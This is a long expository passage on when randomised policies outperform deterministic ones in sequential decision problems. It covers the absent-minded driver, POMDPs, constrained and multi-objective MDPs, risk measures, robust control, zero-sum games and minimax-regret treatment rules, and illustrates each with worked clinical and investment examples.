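The example is also famous because the driver's original plan can look wrong at an exit, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected. Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so a driver at an exit might seem reasonable in believing that it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. A driver who holds this belief and chooses a new q for this exit and any later one will prefer q = 1/3.

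Piccione and Rubinstein discuss one resolution, in which the driver chooses only the present action and assumes that any other decision follows the original plan. The expected payoff is then 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from leaving now and 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 from continuing, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. They do not regard this as the only reasonable resolution. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that the considerations when planning and when acting differ but that there is no paradox. The dispute does not affect the comparison between policies, which uses only their expected payoffs at the start.

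### The same rule at every stage

A stationary policy uses the same rule at every stage. If it is also memoryless, it uses the same distribution over actions each time an observation recurs, as the driver does.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action earns R and moves the system to the other state, while the other earns −R and leaves the system where it is. The action that earns R in one state earns −R in the other.

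Their example has no final stage, and a reward t stages from now counts γᵗ as much as one today. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
| A fair coin at every stage | 0 |
| Alternate between the two actions | 8 at worst |
| See the state and choose the right action | 10 |

A policy that always takes the same action earns 1 at most once, and then −1 for ever. Choosing each action by a fair coin earns 0 on average at every stage. Alternating between the actions earns −1 at most once, at the start, and then 1 for ever. The policies rank in the same order over ten stages without discounting, so the advantage of randomising over repeating one action does not depend on the infinite horizon.

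The alternating policy is deterministic and ignores all observations, but it must track whether the stage is odd or even. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies because they count knowing the time as a form of memory. Randomising partly substitutes for that memory. Here it raises the total from −8 to 0, while tracking the stage raises it to at least 8. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) likewise describes randomisation as a way to simulate memory "to a certain extent".

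Later work examines how much randomisation a stationary memoryless policy needs. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three hidden states and a single observation, in which the best such policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove a general bound for infinite-horizon problems. A deterministic policy gives positive probability to one action for each observation. If there are m actions and u observations are ambiguous, meaning that more than one state can produce each, some optimal stationary policy needs at most u(m − 1) additional positive probabilities, and some problems require that many.

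The maze has ten observations, two of them ambiguous, and four actions, so the limit is 6 additional probabilities out of a possible 30. Two cells of the maze look the same, and any deterministic memoryless policy loops without reaching the reward. The best memoryless policy chooses randomly between east and west in those cells.

In these problems, the policy need not randomise at an observation that identifies the state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves this for discounted rewards by showing that the value is a ratio of two linear functions of the action probabilities at such an observation. Such a ratio, like a linear function, is highest when one action has probability 1.

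It is less clear how often randomising helps in practice. van Zuijlen and Antunes cite several studies in which randomised memoryless policies did better than deterministic ones, but they doubt that this holds in general, partly because of Cohen and Parmentier's results. They also cite a proof that deterministic policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum if they use enough recent observations.

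### Teams

Members of a team share one objective, but each decides using only their own observations and actions. If they remember these, no member faces the same history twice in one run, so the team can remove the randomisation one information set at a time without doing worse. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) reaches the same result by the mixture argument. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) uses this result to restrict the search to deterministic policies. The result requires a shared objective because randomising can help against an opponent.

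For example, suppose two ambulance crews cannot communicate, and each must take a patient to one of two hospitals. Each hospital can treat only one patient at a time. If each crew tosses a fair coin to choose, they go to different hospitals half the time. A dispatcher can ensure that they always go to different hospitals by assigning one crew to the north hospital and the other to the south hospital in advance.

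But if the crews must follow identical instructions, a deterministic instruction always sends both to the same hospital, so coin tosses are better. The instruction is then used twice in the same run, as the driver's is. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute to Isbell a similar interpretation, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation that gives simple instructions to many agents. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs separately on many people's phones. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the system learns little from their reactions, so it is better for each copy to choose at random.

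The vaccination example also fits this pattern, because the rule for individuals applies to both members of a pair. If the rule vaccinates each person with probability p, the average loss is 0.4p + (1 − p)², which is quadratic in p, just as the driver's payoff is quadratic in q.

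## Constraints and several objectives

In the absent-minded driver's problem, randomising helps because the expected payoff is not linear in the action probabilities. A limit on an average can also make randomising worthwhile, even when the expected reward is linear in those probabilities and the decision maker forgets nothing.

Suppose at most half of the patients in the medical example may start with B, perhaps because B begins with a hospital stay. All patients look the same at the start, so a deterministic policy starts either everyone or no one with B. Starting everyone with B breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy starts everyone with A and succeeds with probability 0.60. A doctor who chooses the first treatment by flipping a fair coin meets the limit on average and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.66.

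Both proofs of the theorem replace a randomised choice with one of the options it randomises over. Here, always choosing the better option, B, raises the success rate but breaks the limit.

### How a limit connects different histories

A clinic that may switch at most a third of its patients has a similar problem at the second stage. Switching raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6 for a patient who has not responded to B, so without the limit every such patient should switch. But 60% of patients who start with B do not respond, so the clinic cannot switch them all. Its best deterministic policy is to start with B and never switch, which gives a success rate of 0.54. Switching 5/9 of the non-responders at random uses the whole allowance, since 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/3, and raises the success rate to 0.64.

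Backward induction misses this because it treats each history separately, whereas all histories share the allowance. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that, for the same reason, many approximation methods for unconstrained problems do not carry over directly to constrained ones.

If each switch carries a penalty, decisions at different histories can again be chosen separately. With a penalty of λ per switch, the objective is the probability of success minus λ times the expected number of switches. This is an ordinary expected total, so some deterministic policy maximises it. When λ is below 0.3, the best policy starts with B and switches all the non-responders, which exceeds the allowance. When λ is above 0.3, it starts with B and switches no one. At exactly 0.3 the two policies tie, and randomising between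 them uses up the allowance.

The penalty can also be used to prove that 0.64 is the best possible success rate when at most a third of patients are switched. With λ = 0.3, no policy scores more than 0.54 after the penalty is subtracted. A policy that meets the limit has a penalty of at most 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, so its success rate is at most 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64.

### How much randomisation a constraint requires

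Without constraints, the polytope of occupation measures in the medical example has eight corners, one for each plan. Limiting B to half of patients removes the part of the polytope where more than half start with B, including the corners for the four plans that start with B. The corners for the four plans that start with A remain, and 16 new corners appear, each halfway between a plan that starts with A and one that starts with B. The best of these new corners is halfway between the plans with values 0.60 and 0.72.

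The earlier counting argument also gives a general bound. A corner has at most as many non-zero coordinates as there are equations. Without constraints, this allows one action at each stage and state that the policy reaches. Each constraint adds an equation, so at most one more action can have positive probability. If at least one policy satisfies all K constraints, some optimal policy therefore uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy would.

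Suppose both limits apply, so that at most half of patients may start with B and at most a third may switch. The best policy chooses the first treatment by a fair coin. Non-responders on B, who make up 30% of all patients, all switch because they have the most to gain. This leaves room for another 1/30 of all patients to switch, so non-responders on A each switch with probability 2/15. The policy randomises in exactly two situations, the same as the number of constraints. Its success rate is about 0.617, compared with 0.50 for the best deterministic policy.

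For discounted infinite-horizon problems with M constraints, Feinberg and Shwartz prove the same bound in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. Some optimal policy uses the same randomised rule at every stage and needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. It may still randomise infinitely often, because the system can keep returning to a state where the rule randomises. They therefore construct another optimal policy that stops randomising after some stage, and in which randomisation adds at most M actions over the whole process.

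Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes contains a similar bound. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) applies this theory to trials that compare two treatments over a fixed number of patients. As in the two-armed bandit, the state records the successes and failures of each treatment so far. The design maximises expected successes subject to limits such as a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum power.

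Each limit may use a different prior. For example, the limit on false positives is calculated assuming that the treatments are equally good. The limits are still linear in the occupation measure, because changing the prior multiplies each entry by a factor that does not depend on the policy. With two limits, an optimal design therefore needs to randomise in at most two states, unless the organisers require more randomisation for other reasons.

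The designs by Baas and colleagues did slightly better than an earlier method that also used dynamic programming when the requirements covered both error rates and the accuracy of the estimated effect. They did significantly better when the requirements covered error rates alone.

### Treatments in short supply

With a single decision, the best way to ration a treatment is to rank patients by how much they would benefit. Take the four equal-sized groups from the previous section, and suppose the clinic may use both age and the blood test but can treat only 40% of patients.

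| Patients | Effect of treatment | Share of the group to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Older, positive test | +0.30 | all |
| Younger, positive test | +0.10 | 60% |
| Older, negative test | −0.10 | none |
| Younger, negative test | −0.20 | none |

This rule gains 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.09 per patient on average. The best deterministic rule treats only older patients with a positive test and gains 0.075. Randomising helps only in the group where the supply runs out. If the expected benefit varied continuously between patients, no such group would exist, and the clinic could treat everyone whose expected benefit was above a cutoff.

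In 2016, Luedtke and van der Laan gave a general formula for the best randomised rule in this rationing problem and, under an additional assumption, a formula for the best deterministic rule.

A clinic may still insist on a deterministic rule, for instance because its staff do not want to justify a coin toss to patients. If groups cost different amounts to treat, finding the best deterministic rule means choosing the most beneficial set of whole groups that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If the clinic can randomise, it can easily find the best rule by ranking the groups by benefit per unit of cost, treating them in that order, and randomising within the group where the money runs out.

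A recursion works for deterministic policies if the decision maker also tracks the remaining allowance and divides it among the possible next states. In the switching example, a clinic that starts everyone with B could reserve its whole allowance of 1/3 for non-responders, giving each of them 5/9 of a switch. A deterministic rule cannot use this allowance because it needs a full switch for each non-responder.

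*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) also considers only deterministic policies, but the horizon is infinite and each policy uses the same rule at every stage. Chang derives an equation that links a constrained problem to subproblems built from the same data, and uses it to find approximate solutions.

### Limits that apply in every run

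The fair coin satisfies the limit on B only on average. If 100 patients each toss a coin, there is about a 46% chance that more than 50 start with B, which a clinic with exactly 50 beds cannot allow.

Such a clinic can avoid randomising by treating the 100 patients as one decision problem in which the state records how many beds are left. Running out of beds then removes an action from certain states, and the original theorem applies. For example, giving B to the first 50 patients yields an average success rate of 0.66.

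*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the same distinction for problems where the state includes the remaining budget. Mixing a safe action with a profitable one that breaks the constraint can be strictly better than either alone if the constraint is on an average. If the constraint must hold at every step, the violation still occurs whenever the policy takes the unsafe action. Every action the policy might take must therefore be safe by itself, and randomising among safe actions gains nothing.

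*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves a similar result when part of the state is hidden and the constraint applies at every history. The proof splits an optimal policy at a history where it randomises into several policies, each taking a single action there. Different actions lead to different later histories, so satisfying the constraint by a wide margin after one action cannot compensate for violating it after another. Each of these policies therefore satisfies the constraint, and one of them does at least as well as the original. Repeating this at every history where the policy randomises gives a deterministic optimal policy.

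### Several objectives

A clinic could treat success and avoiding switches as separate objectives instead of limiting the number of switches. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other policy dominates it.

In the medical example, three of the eight plans are not dominated by any other plan:

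| Plan | Probability of success | Share of patients who switch |
|---|---|---|
| Start with B and always continue | 0.54 | 0 |
| Start with A and switch only if no response | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Start with B and switch only if no response | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Randomisation changes this list. A clinic that starts everyone with B and switches 5/6 of the non-responders also switches half of its patients, but succeeds with probability 0.69. This policy dominates the plan that starts with A. It is also efficient, and no deterministic policy has the same pair of results. So randomisation can add efficient policies and make some deterministic ones inefficient.

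Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, give a simpler example with two costs and an infinite horizon. The first action determines which cost the decision maker pays, at 1 per stage from the next stage on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total costs are (9, 0) after one action and (0, 9) after the other. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5), a Pareto-optimal result that no deterministic policy achieves. In any single run, the decision maker still pays 9 of one cost and nothing of the other.

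Whether the coin is an improvement depends on how the decision maker combines the objectives. If only the sum of the two costs matters, all three policies give 9. If the aim is to minimise the larger of the two expected costs, the coin gives 4.5 and each deterministic policy gives 9.

For finite horizons, Mifrani and Noll show that a policy is efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights. For those weights the problem has a single objective, so some deterministic policy achieves the same weighted sum and is also efficient. Randomising is useful only for reaching compromises between such policies. In the clinic's case, the randomised policy is optimal when the weights make one avoided switch worth 0.3 successes, the same value as before. No positive weights make the plan that starts with A optimal.

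Mifrani and Noll find efficient policies using a linear programme with several objectives. Its flow equations are the same as in the single-objective case, so its corners are again deterministic policies. Their algorithm first maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, with arbitrary positive weights, to find one efficient corner. It then examines the neighbouring corners, whose policies differ from the first in the action taken in one state at one stage, and solves a small linear programme to test whether each is efficient. Repeating this from every efficient corner finds all the efficient deterministic policies.

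A mixture of efficient policies may be inefficient, because another policy may dominate it. The efficient solutions form a connected set made up of whole faces of the polytope, so a mixture of policies from the same efficient face is efficient, but a mixture across faces is not necessarily so.

With several objectives, it also matters more whether a policy can use the past. Feinstein and colleagues show that when an achievable pair of costs is chosen separately for each starting state, sometimes no single Markov policy produces all the chosen pairs. Suppose two starting states both lead to the state where the decision maker chooses between the costs. They might want to incur the first cost after one start and the second after the other, but a Markov policy has to act the same way in both cases. This conflict does not arise with a single objective, because one policy is best from every state.

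### Replacing the coin with a measurement

If patients differ in a continuous measurement, the clinic can often use it instead of a coin toss. Suppose the clinic records the blood level of a substance that is unrelated to how patients respond. If it starts patients below the median level on B and the others on A, exactly half start on B and the success rate is again 0.66. This policy is deterministic because it assigns one treatment to each recorded level.

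A measurement with only a few values may not divide patients in the right proportion. If the clinic knew only the answer to an irrelevant yes-or-no question, and 40% of patients answered yes, its best option would be to start those patients on B, which would give a success rate of 0.648.

A distribution over numbers is atomless if no single value has positive probability. With such a distribution, a clinic can divide any group of patients into parts of any size it needs.

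The measurement can also be relevant to the outcome. Suppose the advantage of starting with B rises steadily with a patient's age rank, from 0 for the youngest to 0.24 for the oldest, and still averages 0.12. Assigning B by a fair coin gives it to half of patients and raises the success rate by 0.06. Giving B to the middle half by age produces the same increase. Giving it to the older half raises the success rate by 0.09, to 0.69.

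Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that such a match is always possible for a single decision with finitely many actions. Let the state s have an atomless distribution, let r₁, …, r_d be any d reward functions with finite expectations, and let p(a | s) be any randomised rule. Then some deterministic rule f satisfies

E[rᵢ(s, f(s))] = E[Σ p(a | s) rᵢ(s, a)] for every i from 1 to d.

A limit on B fits this form if one of the rewards is 1 for patients who start with B and 0 for the rest. The original theorem also allows several possible distributions of the state, and later work extended it to infinite action sets (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018, *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*).

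The proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. In the age example, each group of patients has a pair of values, its share of all patients and its total gain from starting with B. The empty group has the pair (0, 0) and the group of all patients has (1, 0.12). The theorem implies that the pairs for all possible groups form a convex set, so some group has the midpoint, (0.5, 0.06), as its pair.

With a fixed horizon, this argument can remove the randomisation from a Markov policy one stage at a time. At each stage, rᵢ includes the expected later rewards under the rest of the policy. If the state at that stage has an atomless distribution, some deterministic rule can replace the randomised one without changing any of the d expected totals. After T replacements the policy is deterministic. In the example with two limits, the clinic could start patients below the median on B, then switch non-responders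 on A whose levels are in the lowest 2/15 of those above the median.

Infinite horizons are harder if the policy must use the same rule at every stage, because changing the rule affects every stage. Feinberg and Piunovskiy call a decision process atomless if the starting distribution and all the transition probabilities are atomless. They prove that, for every policy in such a process with discounted, bounded rewards, there is a deterministic policy that uses the same rule at every stage and has the same d expected totals. The difficult step is showing that the totals achievable by these deterministic policies form a convex set.

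Their theorem also covers "uniformly absorbing" processes, in which the expected time remaining after n stages tends to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for all policies. Finite-horizon problems are uniformly absorbing, but the theorem requires atomless transitions, which is stricter than necessary for them. If the clinic carries a patient's blood level forward in the record, the next state contains that exact level with certainty, so the transition is not atomless. The stage-by-stage argument still works because levels vary continuously across patients.

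The theorem shows that a deterministic policy can match the results of a given policy, but it does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Feinberg and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists for a class of constrained discounted problems with atomless transitions.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, drop the atomless condition. In each state, a chattering policy draws one rule from a fixed, finite list of deterministic rules, with probabilities that may depend on the state. For uniformly absorbing processes with d expected totals, they prove that a chattering policy with at most d + 1 rules can match the totals of any policy. Their later result on mixtures, described earlier, replaces these repeated draws with a single draw at the start.

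Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also describe how constraints affect the extreme points. If p of a policy's expected totals must equal given values, every extreme point of the remaining set is a mixture of at most p + 1 deterministic policies. In an atomless process, every extreme point is deterministic. The medical example shows why. Without the blood measurement, the limit on B falls between the deterministic policies that start no one on B and those that start everyone on it. With the measurement, a deterministic policy can start any given proportion on B, including exactly half.

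These replacements depend on the distribution of patients, which all the theorems take as fixed. If 60% of the patients at another clinic have levels below the first clinic's median, the same rule would start that 60% on B and break the limit. A fair coin would still start half of the clinic's patients on B on average.

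## Risk, unknown probabilities and opponents

A clinic with a limit on beds or switches still maximises an expected total, but many decision makers have other aims. An investor may accept a lower average return if it is steadier, and a health ministry may want to know how badly a programme could turn out if its estimates are wrong. Randomising helps with only some of these aims.

### The mixture test

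Suppose the decision maker gives each policy a score J(F) that depends only on F, the probability distribution of the total reward. Following one policy with probability θ and another with probability 1 − θ produces a mixture of their distributions, θF + (1 − θ)G. Since every randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, randomising cannot help if

J(θF + (1 − θ)G) ≤ max(J(F), J(G))

for every pair of distributions and every θ. If the inequality fails for some pair, a decision maker whose only two options have those distributions does better by tossing a suitably biased coin.

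The expected value of any fixed function of the total passes this test, by the earlier mixture argument. For example, an investor who maximises the expected square root of final wealth is averse to risk but gains nothing by randomising.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, found that randomising cannot reduce risk under most of the risk measures in common use. One of these is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a given share of the worst cases. Under this measure, a coin toss can even increase risk. Suppose one option always loses 1, and another loses 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. In the worst half of cases, each option loses 1 on average, but choosing between them with a fair coin loses 1.25 on average.

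### Mean and variance

The mean minus a positive multiple λ of the variance also passes. If the two policies have means m₁ and m₂, the variance of the mixture is

θ × variance₁ + (1 − θ) × variance₂ + θ(1 − θ)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the variance between the two means. It is never negative, so the mixture's score is at most the weighted average of the two scores. In the medical example, the best plan that starts with A has mean 0.60 and variance 0.24, and the best plan that starts with B has mean 0.72 and variance 0.2016. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a variance of 0.2244, which is the average of the two variances (0.2208) plus the variance between the means (0.25 × 0.12² = 0.0036).

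Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, but the usual recursion may not find it. Suppose an investor first receives $0 or $10 with equal probability, and can then take or refuse a further $2. With λ = 0.2, the four deterministic policies score as follows:

| When the investor takes the $2 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Always | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| Only after $0 | 6 | 16 | 2.8 |
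| Only after $10 | 6 | 36 | −1.2 |

At the second stage, the investor already knows the first payment, so the $2 raises the mean and adds no variance. Under backward induction, the investor therefore always takes it, which gives a score of 2. Under the plan that is best when judged from the start, the investor refuses the $2 after a payment of $10, because taking it would widen the gap between the good and bad outcomes. An objective that makes it optimal to refuse free money may not be sensible.

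*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* gets round the problem with the identity

variance of X = the minimum over y of E[(X − y)²],

where the minimum is at y = E[X]. The objective is then the maximum over y of E[X − λ(X − y)²]. For any fixed y this is an ordinary expectation, so backward induction works once the state also records the rewards received so far. With y = 6, an investor who received $10 compares 10 − 0.2 × 4² = 6.8 for refusing with 12 − 0.2 × 6² = 4.8 for taking, and refuses.

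The right y is the mean of the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. The paper's algorithm starts from any policy, sets y to its mean, solves the problem for that y, and repeats. Starting from "always", it sets y = 7, finds "only after $0", sets y = 6 and stops. It may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. In the paper's numerical tests, it found the overall optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

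### Where a coin toss reduces risk

Many people object to variance because it counts unexpectedly good results as risk. Semi-variance is the average squared shortfall below the mean, with outcomes above the mean counted as zero. The mean minus the semi-variance fails the mixture test.

In an example by Delage and colleagues, a manager must choose one of five projects, each with two equally likely values, in millions of dollars. Project 1 is worth 0.45 or 0.59 and scores 0.52. Project 2 has the best score of any single project, 0.53. Project 4 is worth −0.10 or 5.39 and scores −1.13 because its possible shortfall is large. Yet choosing at random between project 1, with probability 0.81, and project 4, with probability 0.19, scores 0.69.

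The random draw improves the score because the manager measures shortfalls from the mean, which the draw lowers. When the manager picks project 4 with certainty, the mean is about 2.65 and the low value falls 2.75 short of it. Under the random draw, the mean is only 0.92 and the same low value falls 1.02 short. Squaring the shortfalls makes the difference large. If the manager measured them from a fixed target, the score would be an expectation and the random draw would lose its advantage.

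The example also depends on the projects being all-or-nothing. If the manager could put 81% of the money into project 1 and 19% into project 4, and the two were independent, the score would be about 0.79. Delage and colleagues prove that for any convex risk measure, including this one, splitting the money does at least as well as choosing one project at random with those proportions as probabilities.

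A manager who randomises also has a reason to ignore the result. If the draw selects project 1, the manager could raise the score from 0.52 to 0.53 by switching to project 2, and the reason to switch is much stronger if the draw selects project 4. Randomising therefore helps only if the manager is somehow committed to the result, for example by letting a third party carry out the draw. Delage and colleagues accept that some people will see this as a reason to reject such measures, but point out that the measures are routinely used.

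When risk is measured anew at every stage, a randomised policy may also be strictly better than every deterministic one, as *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) notes. The paper gives a special form of the risk measure for which deterministic policies are enough.

### Rewarding randomness itself

Some methods add a bonus for the randomness of the choice. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. With a bonus of τ times the entropy, the objective for a single decision is

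Σ p(a) u(a) − τ Σ p(a) ln p(a),

and the best probabilities are proportional to exp(u(a)/τ). Every action gets a positive probability, however bad it is. For a patient who has not responded to A, with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the doctor would switch with probability 0.88. The chance of success falls from 0.4 to 0.376, and the bonus more than makes up for it.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the score depends on how the doctor chooses as well as on what happens to the patient. Tossing a coin can therefore itself improve the score.

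### Unknown probabilities

Suppose a patient has one of two strains of an infection, and two drugs each cure a different strain. Nobody knows how common the strains are, and the doctor wants the best guaranteed chance of a cure. Choosing either drug with certainty guarantees nothing, since the patient may have the strain it doesn't cure. Choosing between the drugs with a fair coin gives a 1/2 chance of a cure whichever strain the patient has.

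For each strain, the chance of a cure is linear in the probability of giving the first drug, so the averaging lemma holds. But the guaranteed chance of a cure is the smaller of the two strains' chances, and neither drug alone makes both chances large. The minimum of several linear functions can be higher at a mixture than at any of its components.

Delage and colleagues extend this to an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 otherwise. Naming a fixed colour always loses in the worst case, while naming one at random loses with probability 1/K, whatever is in the urn. They use this game to prove that, for every risk measure that is averse to unknown probabilities in their sense and meets a continuity condition, randomising helps in at least one problem.

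They also return to the five projects, now with uncertain probabilities and a manager who maximises the worst-case mean. Within the allowed uncertainty, any one of projects 3, 4 and 5 could be certain to yield the low value, but no two of them could be at once. The best single project guarantees a mean of 0.50, while choosing randomly among projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23 guarantees 1.48.

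### The order of moves

All these guarantees require that the unknown probabilities do not depend on how the coin lands. Theorists describe this by treating the probabilities as the choice of an imaginary opponent, "nature", who knows the decision maker's policy and wants the reward to be low. In the drug example, let nature choose the probability w of the first strain:

| What each side sees | Best deterministic guarantee | Best randomised guarantee |
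|---|---|---|
| Nature sees the drug before setting w | 0 | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0 | 1/2 |
| The doctor sees w before choosing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, each drug has a worst-case value that does not depend on how the doctor chose it. The averaging lemma applies to these values, so randomising cannot help. In the third row, the probabilities are known, so the original theorem applies. Randomising can help only in the second row, where nature can predict a deterministic choice but not the outcome of a coin toss.

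Robust dynamic programming repeats this at every stage. In *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, Shapiro and Li (2024) let nature choose a distribution from a permitted set at each stage while the decision maker chooses an action, neither seeing the other's move. Let Q(a, P) be the expected reward from action a under distribution P, including the guaranteed value of later stages, which is computed by working backwards. A deterministic decision maker can guarantee the largest value, over actions, of the minimum of Q(a, P) over P. A decision maker who randomises chooses a probability distribution over actions to maximise the minimum over P of the average of Q(a, P), and may guarantee more.

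Shapiro and Li show when the two guarantees agree. They assume compact sets of actions and outcomes, continuous costs, and permitted sets of distributions that are convex and vary continuously with the history. Some deterministic policy is then optimal if and only if the problem at every stage, state and history has a saddle point, which is a pair (a*, P*) where a* is the best action against P* and P* is the worst distribution for a*.

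Suppose continuing a treatment succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, switching succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and any combination is possible. Both probabilities can then take their lowest values, 0.2 and 0.4, at once. Switching is the best response to that combination, and no other combination gives switching a lower chance of success, so this is a saddle point and the doctor should always switch. The two drugs have no saddle point because the value of w that is worst for one drug is best for the other.

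The best guarantee also depends on whether nature may choose again at each stage. If a doctor treats two patients in turn with one of the two drugs each, and nature may choose a different strain for each patient, the doctor can guarantee at most 0 expected cures without a coin and 1 by tossing a fair coin for each patient. If both patients must have the same strain, the first result reveals it, and the guarantees rise to 1 without a coin and 1.5 with one. The stage-by-stage model is too pessimistic for a doctor who knows that the strain stays the same.

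When actions are continuous, an intermediate action can often replace randomising between two extremes. Shapiro and Li prove that a deterministic policy is optimal if the action sets and costs are convex and the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus a constant. Their example is a shop that orders stock without knowing the distribution of demand. Suppose demand is between 10 and 20 units, and each unit too many or too few costs $1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between orders of 10 and 20 costs $5 on average, whatever the demand. Ordering 15 costs less than $5 unless demand is exactly 10 or 20, when it costs $5.

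### Real opponents

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the opponent is real rather than imaginary. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and an intruder can enter by either. An intruder who knows that the guard always watches the front door will use the back. If the guard uses a mixed strategy, tossing a fair coin each night to choose a door, the intruder gets caught half the time.

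The guard can even announce that the choice depends on a fair coin, provided the intruder does not see the result. Delage and colleagues describe similar security applications, in which the defender commits to probabilities and the attacker can observe only those probabilities. Randomising does not help if the intruder can see which door the guard is watching, as in the first row of the table.

The theorem still applies against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed and known. An opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is part of the environment. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and no randomised strategy does better. Randomising protects a player from an opponent who can predict or learn the player's choices.

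### Minimising regret

Medical and policy data often leave a treatment's effect uncertain, however many people they cover. For example, if some participants in a trial do not take their assigned treatment, those who comply may differ from those who do not. The data may then give only upper and lower bounds on the effect, a situation economists call partial identification.

Suppose the data show that between 45% and 50% of patients recover without treatment and between 40% and 75% recover with it. The effect of treatment on the recovery rate is then between −0.10 and +0.30. A common approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the loss compared with what one would have achieved knowing the true effect.

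| Rule | Regret if the effect is −0.10 | Regret if the effect is +0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treat everyone | 0.10 | 0 |
| Treat each patient with probability 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, derives the general rule. If the bounds are L < 0 < U, the clinic should treat with probability U/(U − L), which makes the regret equal at both bounds. The largest regret is then −LU/(U − L), which is always less than the smaller of −L and U, the lowest maximum regret that a deterministic rule can achieve.

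A clinic that wants the highest guaranteed recovery rate would treat no one, because the lowest possible recovery rate is 45% without treatment and 40% with it. Randomising cannot raise this guarantee, since both rates could be at their lowest at the same time. Randomising does reduce the maximum regret, because treating and not treating have their largest regrets under different treatment effects. Cui concludes that no rule is optimal in every sense when the data give only bounds.

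The bounds can be wide in practice. Cui studied whether education beyond high school raised young men's chances of earning an above-median wage, and used how close they lived to a college to allow for unrecorded differences between them. The estimated lower bound on the effect was positive for only 323 of 3,010 men.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) explains that Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye worked out optimal treatment rules for such problems when the distribution of the data is known. With a finite sample, the bounds are uncertain too. According to *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), Manski showed in 2007 that a rule based on the sample minimises the largest expected regret if it treats the ideal share of patients on average.

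Without partial identification, the rule that minimises the largest regret is sometimes deterministic, such as treating everyone if the estimated effect is positive. Chance variation in the sample then replaces deliberate randomisation. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification, with normally distributed estimates and wide enough bounds, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them randomise for some data.

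Governments may find it hard to randomise a policy, which is a reason to look for the rule that does so least often. In the main example, a country considers a policy that others have tried and assumes a limit on how much the effect can differ between similar countries. This rule randomises only when the estimated bounds include both positive and negative effects, and not always then. By contrast, a government that maximises its worst-case welfare keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

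How regret is scored also matters. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret before averaging over samples, which penalises rules that switch from treating no one to treating everyone after a small change in the data. Earlier work had shown that the best rules under this criterion always treat a fraction of the population, even without partial identification, and the paper finds that this remains true when the data give only bounds.

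### Whether a prior makes the coin unnecessary

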